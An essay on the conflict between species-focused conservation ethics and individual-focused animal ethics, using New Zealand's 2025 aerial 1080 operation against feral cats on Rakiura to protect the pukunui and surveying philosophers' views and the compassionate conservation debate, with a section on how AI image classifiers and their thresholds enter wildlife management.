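# Conservation Ethics and Animal Welfare in AI-Guided Environmental Management

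## What AI does in wildlife management, and why two ethics disagree about it

Wildlife management means deciding which animals should live in a place, and how many, and then protecting habitat or moving, fencing out or killing animals to achieve that. Managers have begun to use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Software sorts photographs from automatic cameras in forests, counts animals in aerial photographs, and controls whether some traps fire.

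Two traditions in ethics bear on how such programmes should run. Conservation ethics is concerned mostly with species, populations and ecosystems. A species is a kind of organism, a population is the members of one species that live in one area and breed with each other, and an ecosystem is everything that lives in an area together with the soil, water and climate it depends on. Animal ethics starts with the individual animal and whether it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Its main concern is welfare, which is how well or badly an animal's life or death goes for that animal. The two traditions agree on a great deal. Draining a wetland, for example, harms both a frog species and the individual frogs living there. They conflict when people can save a species only by harming sentient animals, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation believed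 in 2025 that it faced such a case.

### The dotterels and the cats of Rakiura

The pukunui, or southern New Zealand dotterel, is a shorebird that once lived across the South Island. It now breeds only on Rakiura (Stewart Island), where it nests on exposed mountain tops. According to the Department of Conservation's *Pukunui 1080 Operational Plan* (2025), its population rose from 62 birds in 1992 to 290 in 2009, fell to 122 in 2016, rose to 173 in 2020 and fell to 101 in 2024. The April 2025 count found 105.

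Feral cats did most of the damage, eating eggs, chicks and adults. They took more males than females because the males sit on the eggs at night, when cats are more active. Responding to a public information request, the Department of Conservation (2025) put the losses at 40 to 50 adults each breeding season and predicted that the bird could disappear within three to five years. A department release from the same month gives less severe figures for the latest season, about 20 adults lost and 24 chicks gained. Rangers had been trapping cats all along. Predator Free NZ's *The rarest bird you’ve never heard of* reports six rangers and 472 cat traps. The rangers had caught 122 cats since November 2022, according to Hancock's *A 1080 feral cat plan is dividing Stewart Island*, but rats stole the bait before cats reached it, and new cats moved into cleared areas.

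So the Department turned to 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), a poison that New Zealand has used against introduced mammals since the 1950s. Cats do not eat the cereal pellets that carry it, but rats do, so the plan was to poison the island's abundant rats from the air and thereby poison the cats that ate them, a method called secondary poisoning. The Department of Conservation's *Three feral cats in one photo* (2025) announced an operation over about 43,000 hectares; the helicopters eventually covered some 40,500. They first spread harmless pellets to accustom the animals to eating them, then dropped 82 tonnes of toxic pellets on 21 and 22 August 2025.

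The Bioeconomy Science Institute's *Impact of aerial 1080 baiting with deer-repellent and standard bait* (2026) compared camera records from two baited areas and one unbaited area for the four weeks before and after the bait drop. Cat sightings fell from 34 to none in the baited areas and rose from 30 to 37 in the unbaited area. The institute estimates a fall of more than 98 per cent, though with so few sightings the true figure could be as low as about 81 per cent. People had feared for kiwi, but the cameras recorded them as often after the drop as before.

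The birds also did well. According to the Department of Conservation's *Pukunui population up 52 percent thanks to feral cat control* (2026), observers counted 153 pukunui in April 2026, and the Department added its usual 5 per cent for absent birds to reach 160. Of the 97 adults known from the year before, 91 had survived.

It is harder to say how much of that rise the poison explains, because the count covers the whole population, the baited area included only about 40 per cent of the breeding area, and there was no comparison flock to show how the birds would have fared without the drop. But the fall in losses of known adults, from the usual 40 or 50 to six, is difficult to attribute to chance. The Department has taken blood from the new birds to establish their parentage, which should show where on the island they fledged. It plans no drop in 2026, and cameras have already detected cats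 at the edges of the baited area.

White-tailed deer, which the operation was not meant to affect, fared much worse than expected. The Department used pellets with a deer repellent in the hunting blocks, about a fifth of the area, and ordinary pellets elsewhere. Deer sightings fell from 81 to 22 in the repellent area and from 214 to 6 in the ordinary area, but rose from 242 to 291 on unbaited ground, which shows the seasonal change. Had the repellent area followed the same trend, it would have had about 97 sightings, and 22 is 77 per cent below that. The institute's statistical model, which also allows for differences between cameras, puts the decline at 75 per cent in the repellent area and 97 per cent in the ordinary one. Deer deaths on this scale are inferred from the drop in sightings. Nobody made a formal search for carcasses, although people who walked the repellent area afterwards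 found four dead deer.

### Two ways of counting the same operation

These figures are easy to judge for someone whose concern is preserving species. Cats, rats, possums and white-tailed deer are in no danger of extinction, while the pukunui was perhaps a few seasons from it. That concern has to extend slightly to cover the pukunui, which is a subspecies with northern relatives that nest on beaches elsewhere. Its loss would still have been permanent, whereas the Department of Conservation's *New research on 1080 bait impact on Rakiura deer* (2026) estimates that the deer will return to their old numbers in three to four years.

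In this way of thinking, a species' origin also matters. A native species reached a place without human help, while an introduced species lives where people brought it. Conservationists call an introduced species invasive when it spreads and does damage, but this doesn't mean the animal is to blame. New Zealand put feral cats on its national eradication list in 2025, and Makere Jenner leads a Māori project to remove them from another island, Aotea. She told RNZ's *Bringing Aotea back to life through a te ao Māori lens* (2026) that "it's not the cat's fault". For her, this means that people owe the land a repair because they brought the cats. An animal advocate could start from the same premise and conclude that people owe the cats something too.

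Someone who counts each sentient animal has more to weigh before reaching a verdict. The cats on Rakiura died by eating poisoned rats, and Scoop's *Feral Cats On The Predator Free 2050 List?*, a press release against the killing of cats, describes "prolonged sickness and painful deaths". It also calls the method illegal, which is the campaigners' own reading of the law. Greg North, a hunter on the island, also told Hancock he was uncomfortable with a slow death from 1080 when an accurate shot kills quickly.

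Cats were a small part of the killing, though the public argument has mostly been about cats and birds. Before the drop, cameras in the two baited areas recorded 1,392 sightings of deer, possums, rats and cats, of which only 34 were cats. One animal could be sighted more than once, and the researchers had set the cameras for deer, so smaller animals are probably underrepresented. Counted as individuals, most of the animals must have been rats and possums.

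A person who counts individuals need not oppose the drop, because a living cat goes on killing birds, lizards and rats for years, and those deaths count too. But such a person needs to know what harm each choice does to the animals, and most of that information is missing for Rakiura. The monitoring gives percentages, but not how many cats or deer died or how long any of them took to die.

The two rules also differ over what should happen next. The Department says that one drop every two to three years, on average, keeps predators scarce. This is sustained control, which means repeated killing with no end date. The wider programme, Predator Free Rakiura, aims at eradication, the removal of every rat, possum, hedgehog and feral cat from the island. If it worked, it would kill a great many animals once and few afterwards. Someone who counts species has no direct reason to prefer either approach,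 provided the birds live. For someone who counts animals, the difference could be enormous, but the chance that eradication fails could be very high too. North expects that the last rat will always escape, in which case permanent control would go on killing animals after the eradication attempt had already killed a great many.

### The steps of an AI-guided programme

On Rakiura, the Department of Conservation used AI only to help sort photographs from its cat and possum cameras. The deer researchers went through theirs by eye. A trial of rat eradication produced another 1.5 million images, and according to the Department's *Predator control positive news for pukunui* (2025), people would have to identify most of those by eye too, to tell three species of rat apart. People made the decisions. Three officials had to agree before the helicopters flew, and any one of five could stop them. The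 operation still went through the same steps as a more automated programme, and software can be used at each of them.

1. Someone sets a goal, such as the Department's target of at least 300 pukunui by 2035.
2. Sensors gather data: for *Schrödinger’s Penguin?* (2026), researchers surveyed the entire range of the erect-crested penguin with drones.
3. A classifier, which is a program that assigns each image or sound to a category, turns the data into records of animals, as when AI helped to group the Rakiura photographs by species.
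4. A model predicts what will happen next; Predator Free Rakiura is gathering data for one that will estimate how fast pests recover and reinvade.
5. A person or a program chooses an action, and here the Department of Conservation chose aerial poison because work on the ground could not cover enough of the breeding habitat.
6. People or machines carry the action out: the Department of Conservation's plan for Rakiura had helicopter pilots spread the bait along GPS flight lines, with an analyst processing the flight data about once an hour.
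7. Someone reviews the result, as the Department does with its flock count each April.

In the third step, the classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the image fits the category better. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the program against images whose content they know. The user then picks a threshold and accepts the answers that score above it. The system can still report a target that is not there, such as a cat in a picture of a possum (a false positive), or miss one that is there (a false negative).

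False positives are a serious problem when the animal is rare. The cameras in the deer study took 401,768 photographs, three-quarters of them triggered by wind in the vegetation, and recorded 144 cat sightings. If a classifier had wrongly reported a cat in one photograph in a thousand, it would have produced about 400 false reports, which would have obscured the finding that no cats remained on the baited ground. A higher threshold removes many false reports but also misses some real cats, and the Department warns that a single cat can destroy several nests in quick succession.

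### Value judgements that nobody labels as such

Choosing that threshold is more than a technical decision, because it determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. A false positive in a survey wastes a ranger's afternoon, but in a lethal trap it kills an animal by mistake, while a false negative may lead to the loss of a bird's nest. Measures of accuracy can't show how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative.

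Judgements of this sort begin with the goal. The Rakiura plan aims for a flock of at least 105 in April 2026, on the way to 300, and for cuts of 95 per cent in rats and possums and 98 per cent in feral cats. None of its targets concerns suffering. The choice of which animals to kill depends on what people want from the island, and does not consistently follow either the animals' origin or the harm they do. Deer are introduced, browse the native forest and sometimes eat pukunui eggs, yet the programme spares them because some islanders value them for hunting and income. Southern black-backed gulls are native, but the Department controlled them at one site because they probably eat eggs and chicks.

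Deciding which populations to count together is another such choice. The penguin survey found about 27,800 breeding pairs on the Bounty Islands, where numbers seem stable, and about 29,800 on the Antipodes Islands, where they have fallen by more than 40 per cent since the mid-1990s. Assessed as one species, the penguins would probably move to a less urgent threat category. But the same drone images give anyone who cares about the Antipodes population, or about the birds in it, reason for more concern.

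The label a classifier gives an animal can reflect a policy. After a camera recorded a black cat at an albatross colony near Dunedin, a local conservationist told Dear, in *Black cat spotted at albatross colony*, that the rules treat every cat inside a nature reserve as feral. A classifier that labels the animal "feral cat" would be applying that rule, since the cat's appearance doesn't show whether it is feral. The label has consequences for pets that enter reserves. The Otago Daily Times' *Cats pose threat to native wildlife in Queenstown wetland* reports that cats triggered cameras at the wetland 44 times in 21 nights, and that most of the visitors appeared to be pets, some of them wearing collars.

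Predicting outcomes and choosing an action involve an unstated judgement about risk. An earlier trial of the deer repellent had been inconclusive because possums and rats removed most of the bait before deer came to it. The Department expected some deer to die but went ahead without knowing how many. That decision is defensible, given that 105 birds were left and a breeding season was about to start, but the deer bore the risk. The Department tried to protect them only in the hunting blocks, at the request of hunters' organisations.

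The final review of an operation depends on who interprets the results. In Scoop's *Rakiura Predator Control Success Gives Hope For Future Kākāpō Return*, the conservation group Forest & Bird, which sees the deer as a burden on the forest, lists the fall in their numbers among the operation's good results. NZDA, the deerstalkers' association, calls the same fall devastating and wants legal protection for the herd. Neither group bases its judgment on what the deer experienced when poisoned.

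## Deciding what has moral value: species, ecosystems or individual animals

The idea that people can wrong an ecosystem, and not only the creatures in it, owes most to Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager. In his 1949 essay "The Land Ethic", Leopold wrote that people belong to a community that includes the soils, waters, plants and animals around them, and he judged acts by whether they help to keep that community whole, stable and beautiful. Philosophers call this kind of view holism, because it gives species, ecosystems or other wholes a value beyond that of their individual members. Leopold hunted from boyhood and never thought his ethic forbade killing a deer.

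Conservation biology began from similar commitments. Michael Soulé, one of its founders, proposed in 1985 that the field should treat the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution as good, and he treated animal welfare as a separate concern. He offered these norms as postulates, so they give sceptics little reason to change their minds. Katz, in *Taking natural harms seriously in compassionate conservation* (2024), blames the separation of conservation from animal welfare for some of the field's harsher methods, such as releasing diseases and predators to control introduced species.

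### The land ethic and its trouble with people

*Animal Liberation* (1980), by the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, applies Leopold's rule to animals. If the good of the community is the measure, an animal's worth depends on its species' role in the community and on how many of them there are. The preciousness of a single deer is "inversely proportional to the population of the species". Shooting white-tailed deer can be a duty where the herd is wrecking its surroundings, while people should protect the rare lynx. Honeybees have a stronger claim than rabbits, even though rabbits are more sensitive. Domestic animals rank lowest. Callicott called them living artifacts, and he worried that livestock gone wild would compete with native animals for food and space.

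Callicott defended this by comparing a community to a body. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall), had said that a community's interest is just the sum of its members' interests. Callicott replied that nobody thinks a body's interest is just the sum of its cells' interests, since hard exercise stresses and wears out cells but does the person good.

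The trouble is that humans belong to the biotic community too, and there are a great many of them. Callicott accepted the implication. He suggested that the human population should perhaps be about twice that of bears, allowing for size, and he treated misanthropy among environmentalists as a sign of how far they had moved beyond a human-centred ethic. Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, recounts how animal advocates used this sort of rhetoric against him. In the best-known reply, Tom Regan (1983), who argued that animals have rights, gave the name "environmental fascism" to any view that lets people sacrifice the individual for the greater biotic good.

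Callicott tried to repair the damage in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1988). In *‘Back Together Again’ Again* (1998), he repudiated many of his earlier conclusions, though he still thought the distinction between the two ethics was basically sound. He later argued that duties come from belonging to communities. The family is the oldest, followed by the clan, the tribe and the nation, and the biotic community is another. He also came to say that the land ethic leaves ordinary human morality intact and that human morality takes priority.

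This protects people from Leopold's rule, but on grounds other than the good of the land. Once there is a second source of duties, an animal advocate can fairly ask why it should protect only people. Callicott came to accept duties to domestic animals, and wrote of an unspoken contract between them and us. It is hard to tell whether that contract covers feral cats, whose ancestors were party to it but which may never have encountered any people except trappers. In *Solidarity with Animals*, Callicott (2023) still objects that animal ethicists' main arguments give no role to sympathy or affection.

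### Singer, Regan and the divorce

Peter Singer's principle is that like interests deserve like consideration, whoever has them. A given amount of pain therefore counts the same in a rat as in a person, though the two can still be treated differently because a person has many interests that a rat lacks. Anyone who wants to discount the rat's pain must name a relevant difference. The usual candidates are reason and language, but human infants lack both, and nobody discounts their pain. That leaves the capacity to suffer as the criterion for consideration. Because Singer is a utilitarian, he then adds up the interests.

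Regan thought the adding up was the mistake. In his view, any animal that is the "subject of a life", with experiences and a welfare of its own, has rights that nobody may override just because others would benefit. Such an animal has the same rights whether its species is endangered or common.

Both views have difficulty explaining why anyone should care more about the last hundred pukunui than about a hundred common gulls. Singer can point to the people who would miss the pukunui, but Callicott took this to show that Singer had no reason to value the species itself. Regan was more hopeful, suggesting that respecting the rights of every individual in a biotic community would preserve the community. Mark Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, said that this was an empirical claim and that it was false. The case of Rakiura seems to support him, at least for island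 birds. If the rangers had respected every cat's rights, the pukunui might soon have died out, according to the Department of Conservation's forecast.

Sagoff's own argument is best read as a dilemma for the animal advocate. An advocate who says only that people shouldn't be cruel to animals is stating a platitude, since everyone agrees. The more interesting claim is that people must relieve animal suffering wherever they reasonably can. But most animal suffering happens in the wild, where predation, hunger, disease and cold kill most animals before they mature. A consistent advocate should therefore want to put out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat the animals' dens, and perhaps turn the national parks into farms. Sagoff concluded that "[e]nvironmentalists cannot be animal liberationists" because they have to regard such measures as absurd.

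The argument's weak point is the step from a duty not to harm animals to a duty to help them. Someone can hold that people must not kill or injure wild animals but deny that they must also help them survive the winter. Sagoff replies that basic human rights include a claim to rescue from starvation, and that a right should mean the same thing for an animal. This reply has some force against people who use the language of rights loosely, but less against those who think duties to help depend on a relationship, as many people believe even about other people.

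### Can a species have interests?

Much of this dispute depends on whether a kind of animal can have interests beyond those of its individual members. If the pukunui as a kind has an interest in surviving, managers who poison cats to protect it are weighing that interest against the cats' interests. If only individual birds have interests, the managers are weighing the cats' lives against the birds' lives, plus whatever value there is in having pukunui in the world.

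The case for species' interests usually starts with plants. Drought is bad for an oak, although the oak presumably feels nothing, so it seems a thing can have interests without being aware of them. Several philosophers have argued along these lines that every living organism has a good of its own, and Lawrence Johnson extended the idea to species and ecosystems in 1991. Singer replies that a tree needs water only in the sense that a car needs oil. Katz adds that the basis of the oak's good is very hard to identify, and that the best attempts also seem to imply that crystals, flames and hurricanes have a good of their own.

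Even if an oak has moral value, its species may not. Although Callicott is the land ethic's chief defender, he concedes that species, communities and ecosystems have no interests as such. This weakens his earlier analogy with the body, where a person's good can differ from the sum of her cells' good since she has interests of her own.

Suppose the pukunui began to breed with their northern relatives, and after fifty years every bird on Rakiura was a healthy hybrid. The pukunui would be gone, and many people would feel the loss. But no bird need have suffered or died early, and it is very hard to find one for which the change was bad. Talk of what is "good for the species" can still be a convenient shorthand. Katz reports Jeff Sebo's point that a manager who cares only about individuals may sensibly plan in terms of species, provided that what helps the species also helps the individuals.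 Nobody can assume this in a conflict like the one on Rakiura.

So the value of a species looks more like the value of something rare, beautiful, useful or irreplaceable, though it can still be great. Jamieson distinguishes primary value, which belongs to creatures whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view, from derivative value, which depends on how a thing fits into those creatures' lives. Works of art have derivative value, yet people value them for their own sake and sometimes put them ahead of lives. Jamieson's example is Churchill's evacuation of art from wartime London, which used resources that could have gone to saving people. A river or a species could matter in the same way, and an animal liberationist could fight for it as hard as anyone.

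This is probably the most plausible account of what a species is worth, but it doesn't settle whether to kill animals to save one. Callicott points out that Jamieson gives no rule for when derivative value should take priority, and Jamieson leaves culling unresolved. The art example also gives less support for killing than it seems to, because Churchill diverted resources without killing anyone. A museum may spend money on a painting when a hospital could have used it, but a curator may not shoot a bystander to save the painting. If animals have even a weak version of the bystander's protection, the analogy supports paying for rangers and fences, but poisoning animals needs further justification.

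A second worry is that derivative value depends on someone caring. Callicott imagines an undiscovered plant, much like its relatives, with no use or beauty that anyone would notice. Its extinction could hardly harm people, though some animal might need it. Richard Routley had posed a starker case in 1973, in which the last man alive destroys mountains and salt marshes that no conscious being will ever see again. Many people feel that he does wrong, and some philosophers took this to show that nature has value even when nobody is there to value it. Jamieson thinks there is no such value, and notes that people might instead be reacting to the man's character. He suggests taking people who don't care about deserts camping in them, but admits that this won't persuade everyone.

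### What Varner and Palmer add

Gary Varner, writing as an animal liberationist, defends what he calls therapeutic hunting, which must aim to secure the overall welfare of the hunted species, the integrity of its ecosystem, or both. The easy case is a deer herd that is about to outgrow its food. Shooting some of the deer saves others from starving and protects the forest, so the animal advocate and the environmentalist can support the same cull for different reasons. That agreement depends on the cull helping both the hunted animals and their ecosystem. Killing the cats on Rakiura did nothing for cats, so Varner's definition would cover that aim only through its clause about ecosystems, the part an animal advocate has least reason to accept.

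Other philosophers reject the assumption that all sentient animals have the same claim on everyone. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) describes relational accounts, on which people owe more to animals they have domesticated or dealt with directly than to wild animals in general. Palmer defended such a view in 2010. It fits the common intuition that someone who keeps a dog must feed it but need not feed wild foxes. The view is hardest to defend in cases involving strangers. A hiker who finds an injured stranger must help, and it is not obvious why the same hiker may walk past a tortoise stuck on its back when righting it would take no real effort. A relational theorist can accept a weak duty to help the tortoise, but must then explain why that duty is weak.

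### The cats and the dotterels under each view

None of these philosophers wrote about Rakiura. The verdicts below are what their principles seem to imply for the poison drop of 2025.

| View | Verdict on the drop | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold and the early Callicott | In favour: it removed introduced predators and helped a rare native bird. | Evidence that the native community ends up worse off, for instance because surviving rats multiply without cats. |
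| Singer | Open until someone adds up the suffering and the lost life on both sides. | If the count favours the drop, finding that the spared prey soon die just as badly. |
| Regan | Against: the birds' rarity gives nobody a licence to kill cats, rats or possums. | Nothing about numbers. The target would have to lack a mental life, as some introduced insects may. |
| Jamieson | Leans in favour if the pukunui is irreplaceable and gentler methods have failed. | A workable way to save the bird without killing, or a loss that people could make good from the northern birds. |
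| Varner | In favour of the aim, through the ecosystem clause; poison is not hunting. | Evidence that the ecosystem would recover without the killing. |
| Palmer | Divided: people brought the cats, and so they owe something both to the cats and to the birds the cats eat. | If responsibility fades with time, a long enough line of cats born wild. |

In two of these rows, the cats' origin affects their moral standing in opposite ways. For the early Callicott, descent from domestic animals lowers a cat's standing because it makes the cat an extension of human works into the wild. On a relational view, the same descent can raise it, since people made the cats what they are and carried them to the island. If a programme records an animal only as "introduced", that label doesn't settle which view is right, because both rely on the same fact.

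Singer's row needs more than a tally of bodies. The usual utilitarian argument for killing a cat is that one death prevents many. Suppose the cat would have killed *n* more animals. For each of them, let *g* be the value of the extra life it gets once the cat is gone, *c* the badness of being killed by a cat, and *d* the badness of the death it gets later instead. The prey then gain

*n* × (*g* + *c* − *d*).

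This has to be weighed against the life the cat loses and the suffering of its death by poison, minus the suffering of the death it would otherwise have had. Counting only the *n* lives saved leaves out *d* and treats *g* as a full life.

Both assumptions are doubtful for most small animals. Sagoff uses rough figures to suggest that a pigeon might have 150 chicks in her lifetime and a mouse 1,000 young. If the population is stable, one offspring survives to replace each parent, so all but about two of the pigeon's chicks die before they can breed. A spared chick may starve a month later, or may survive by eating what another chick needed. Sparing it could even reduce total welfare if its extra life is short and its later death is bad enough.

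Adult pukunui support the argument better. Nearly all the known adults survived the year after the drop, so a bird that escapes the cats probably gains a good deal. But the cats had been killing only a few dozen adults a season, and the bait probably killed far more rats and possums than that. A utilitarian who supports the drop must therefore rely mainly on the benefit to other prey, including what the rats and possums would have eaten, and the Rakiura monitoring provided neither *n* nor *d* for any of that prey. Someone who thinks the result was obviously worth it very likely values the pukunui as a kind, whatever argument they give.

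### Managing ecosystems for the welfare of wild animals

If the spared prey die badly anyway, a utilitarian has a reason to do something about those deaths too. Sandler and Palmer review a movement whose members draw this conclusion and want people to manage ecosystems primarily for the welfare of the sentient animals in them. Compassionate conservationists, who object to killing and harming animals for conservation, still accept conservation's aims and use welfare to limit how people pursue them. In the newer movement, welfare is the aim, and suffering counts whether or not people caused it. In 1984, Sagoff described a similar position as one no environmentalist could take seriously. Much of that position now has researchers and funders, many of them connected with effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

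Advocates of helping wild animals appeal to beneficence and to justice. The argument from beneficence is that if a hiker should help an injured stranger, and species is no excuse for indifference, the hiker should also help a tortoise in need. Martha Nussbaum argues from justice. She holds that people now dominate the whole world, so wild animals already live under human political power, and that a just society would secure each of them a decent chance to flourish, including some protection from predators and disasters.

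Near-term proposals are modest and include vaccination, fertility control, and help for animals caught in extreme weather. Some advocates also want to eliminate the New World screwworm, a parasite that causes extensive suffering in wild animals, if this can be done without causing more suffering elsewhere. The long-term ideas go much further, and include altering predators genetically so that they no longer hunt, and altering highly prolific species so that they have fewer young. Advocates accept that nobody could responsibly attempt these changes yet, and ask for research first.

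The conflict with conservation is over aims as well as methods. Conservationists try to protect ecological processes that include predation, competition and hunger, but on this view those are what is wrong with nature. Sandler and Palmer ask what would be left of protected areas, reintroductions, captive breeding and the concept of an invasive species if welfare were the only test. The Department of Conservation's target of 300 pukunui would no longer be a goal in itself. A larger flock would be better only if the birds' lives are good on balance, and that judgement might also have to account for the insects they eat, whose sentience scientists still dispute.

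Some critics deny that welfare consists only of experience, or that people know best how a wild animal should live. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka regard wild animals as sovereign communities, which outsiders have no right to reorganise. Pluralists say that ecosystems have cultural, scientific and historical value that nobody can convert into welfare. The most practical objection is that the effects of intervening are hard to predict. In a food web, helping one animal commonly hurts another, and Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves argue that there is no reason to expect interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. Advocates answer that this is why the whole system has to change, but small steps may not achieve that, and Sandler and Palmer suspect that the result would resemble a large zoo more than a working ecosystem.

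They also point out an implication that most people will find hard to accept. If wild lives are mostly bad, people can't improve them, and welfare outranks everything else, then fewer sentient wild animals would be better, and the massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years starts to seem like a good thing. An advocate can avoid this conclusion by giving up any of the three premises. The first is open to doubt on the evidence, since Heather Browning and Walter Veit question whether wild animals fare as badly as the movement supposes. But if most wild lives are worth living, the case for remaking nature is much weaker, and killing a healthy rat or cat does that animal more harm.

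## Deciding whether conservation may kill: the dispute over compassionate conservation

Many conservation managers have to decide whether to kill animals. Compassionate conservationists accept conservation's aims but hold that people should almost never kill or hurt sentient animals to achieve them. Their movement grew out of a workshop at the University of British Columbia in 2008 and a conference at Oxford, and supporters later set up a research centre in Sydney. Critics, many of them working conservation biologists, think that following this principle would allow preventable extinctions.

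### Four principles and a virtue

*Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues, 2018) sets out the movement's four principles. "Do no harm", borrowed from medicine, means that managers should distrust the urge to intervene, since doing nothing may be better than risking more harm than good. "Individuals matter" means that a wild animal has value of its own, beyond what it contributes to its population. "Inclusivity" extends that value to all wildlife, whether common or rare, native or introduced. "Peaceful coexistence" means that people in conflict with animals should look first at changing their own behaviour.

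Wallach and her co-authors criticise, for example, a Canadian programme that killed more than 1,000 wolves between 2005 and 2014 to protect threatened caribou. The programme poisoned wolves with strychnine, shot them from aircraft, and tracked radio-collared wolves back to their packs. They object to the suffering and also cite evidence that the programme won't save the herds, because extractive industry is the main threat to the caribou.

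The authors base their argument on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. A compassionate person notices the suffering of others and tries not to inflict it without good reason. On this view, someone planning a cull should ask what kind of person would order it, as well as what it would achieve.

### The argument from personhood

Two years later, a larger group, again led by Arian Wallach, offered another foundation for compassionate conservation in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*. Wallach, Batavia and colleagues argue that every sentient animal is a person in the ethical sense, meaning someone who is owed respect and whom nobody should treat merely as a means. Because they also hold that conservation should treat persons with compassion, they conclude that it should treat all sentient animals with compassion.

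The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the second premise is true. The authors defend it by pointing out that many animals think, feel and form relationships, and that no clean biological line separates humans from other animals. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to define personhood narrowly. These are good reasons to give animals a lot of moral weight, but they don't show that a rat has the same protection against being killed as a human being. The authors also accept that people may owe different things to different persons.

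They are more convincing when they point out a gap in the critics' argument. Critics often argue that killing is sometimes necessary to protect biodiversity and is therefore sometimes right, but this follows only if people may do to animals whatever conservation's goal requires. Hardly anyone would accept that premise about humans, so critics have to explain why it holds for animals.

But one of the paper's own arguments has a similar flaw. The argument is that because biodiversity includes all life, protecting biodiversity means protecting all life. This doesn't follow, because a seed bank can preserve the diversity of wheat without saving every grain.

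### When every option harms animals

The two foundations overlap, since the 2020 paper still calls compassion a virtue, but they give different guidance when a manager can't avoid harm. In 2018 Wallach and colleagues admitted that they could offer only a brief reflection on such cases, which was that a compassionate person will endure the pain of an impossible choice. This describes how to feel about the decision but leaves the decision open. Two managers could feel the same deep regret, yet one could poison the cats on Rakiura while the other refused and watched the pukunui disappear.

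The personhood version is firmer. Under it, "conservation objectives founded on mass killing would become inconceivable", although its proponents accept that people will sometimes harm persons. This seems to rule out a national target for killing cats. It might allow a ranger to shoot one stoat beside the last nest of a species, but there is no rule for such a case.

Individual members of the movement differ even more. Johnson, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences Matter*, report that the 2018 statement's senior author finds all killing for conservation unacceptable. They contrast this view with earlier writings, including a 2015 paper in which Daniel Ramp and Marc Bekoff denied that the welfare of individuals outranks that of species.

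The most thorough survey of the dispute is Coghlan and Cardilini's *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate*. Both signed the 2020 personhood paper, so they write more as participants than as neutral reviewers. They found that some proponents would accept rare, last-resort killing if it were nearly certain to save an endangered species. Others regard such cases as dilemmas in which killing and not killing are both wrong. In their account, proponents share a high threshold for killing, whereas mainstream conservation has a low one.

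The Rakiura poison drop was close to a last resort, since the pukunui was near extinction and trapping had failed. But the poison probably killed many more animals of other species than it did cats. Coghlan and Cardilini list refusing to cause relatively indiscriminate harm among compassionate conservation's basic commitments, so even the movement's more permissive members would probably have opposed the drop.

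### Inaction also kills

Coghlan and Cardilini took 117 critical quotations from 11 articles and reduced them to 52 separate criticisms. They say they examined 33 closely, though their table marks 37 as significant or recurring. They reject the charge of "science denialism" because a denialist is someone who can't be reasoned with, and a person can doubt the value of a cull and still be open to reason. They also reject the claim that the movement "is not conservation", since the meaning of the word doesn't include killing animals. Both rejections seem right. Other criticisms are harder to dismiss, and the most serious is that refusing to kill some animals can cause more animals to die overall.

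Johnson and colleagues give the example of Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where introduced mice eat nearly two million seabird chicks a year. Some of the island's native species are close to extinction, and direct observation suggests that many chicks suffer severely. In Australia, thousands of feral horses starved after people failed to cull them.

Proponents reply that they do support intervening, by restoring habitat, protecting large predators that keep smaller ones in check, guarding livestock with dogs and, in some circumstances, putting up temporary fences. These measures are real alternatives in many places, but it is hard to see how any of them would stop mice on a remote island. They can also backfire. Johnson and colleagues cite a case in which farmers brought in guard dogs to avoid killing predators, but the dogs and farmers together then killed more individuals of some predator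 species than before.

A second reply is that nobody knows whether much lethal control works. The 2018 paper cites a finding that 68 per cent of Australian culling programmes for medium-to-large wild mammals monitored neither the animals they killed nor the species they were meant to help, and that fewer than 3 per cent followed basic experimental design. This is damaging to those programmes, but it means that their effects are unknown, not that they had none. The criticism does not apply to the Rakiura drop, because researchers compared the results with unbaited ground.

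The deeper reply is that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. Coghlan and Cardilini use the familiar example of a doctor, who may not kill one patient for organs even to save several others. If a mouse has anything like a patient's moral standing, nobody may poison it to save chicks either. This position is consistent, but on Gough Island it would mean letting a great many chicks die. It is also harder to accept there than in the hospital, because people brought the mice to the island. The ecologists Don Driscoll and Maggie Watson argue that this human responsibility gives conservationists a positive duty to the animals that introduced species harm.

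Both groups of proponents suspect that their critics rely on a belief in human superiority. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mice and the chicks are all animals, and someone could rank them equally and still want fewer of them to die. The suspicion has more force against critics who would count lives this way for mice but never for people. Most critics presumably hold that position, and they should explain why they treat the two cases differently.

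### Whether killing can be compassionate

Some critics of compassionate conservation accept that compassion should guide conservation but argue that it can justify killing. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* argues that compassion can support a harmful policy in a tragic situation and that conservationists regularly face such situations, so a compassionate conservationist may regularly support harmful policies.

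In 2020 Wallach and colleagues replied that critics had changed the meaning of "compassion". They held that a compassionate person follows the Golden Rule towards every person, human or not, and that nobody would call the lethal control of a human population compassionate, whatever its results. Coghlan and Cardilini distinguish feeling compassion from having a compassionate policy. A politician who cuts off benefits for the long-term unemployed may sincerely feel for them, but opponents can still say that the policy lacks compassion. Similarly, the people who run culls may feel sorry for the animals, but that doesn't answer the movement's objection.

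This is a good defence of the movement's vocabulary, but it makes the vocabulary less useful as an argument. If a cull counts as uncompassionate because it wrongs the animals, calling it uncompassionate can't show that it wrongs them. The two sides agree that some mercy killing is acceptable. Bekoff accepts euthanasia, case by case, for an animal that faces prolonged suffering and likely death. A poisoned rat is different because it is killed for the sake of something else.

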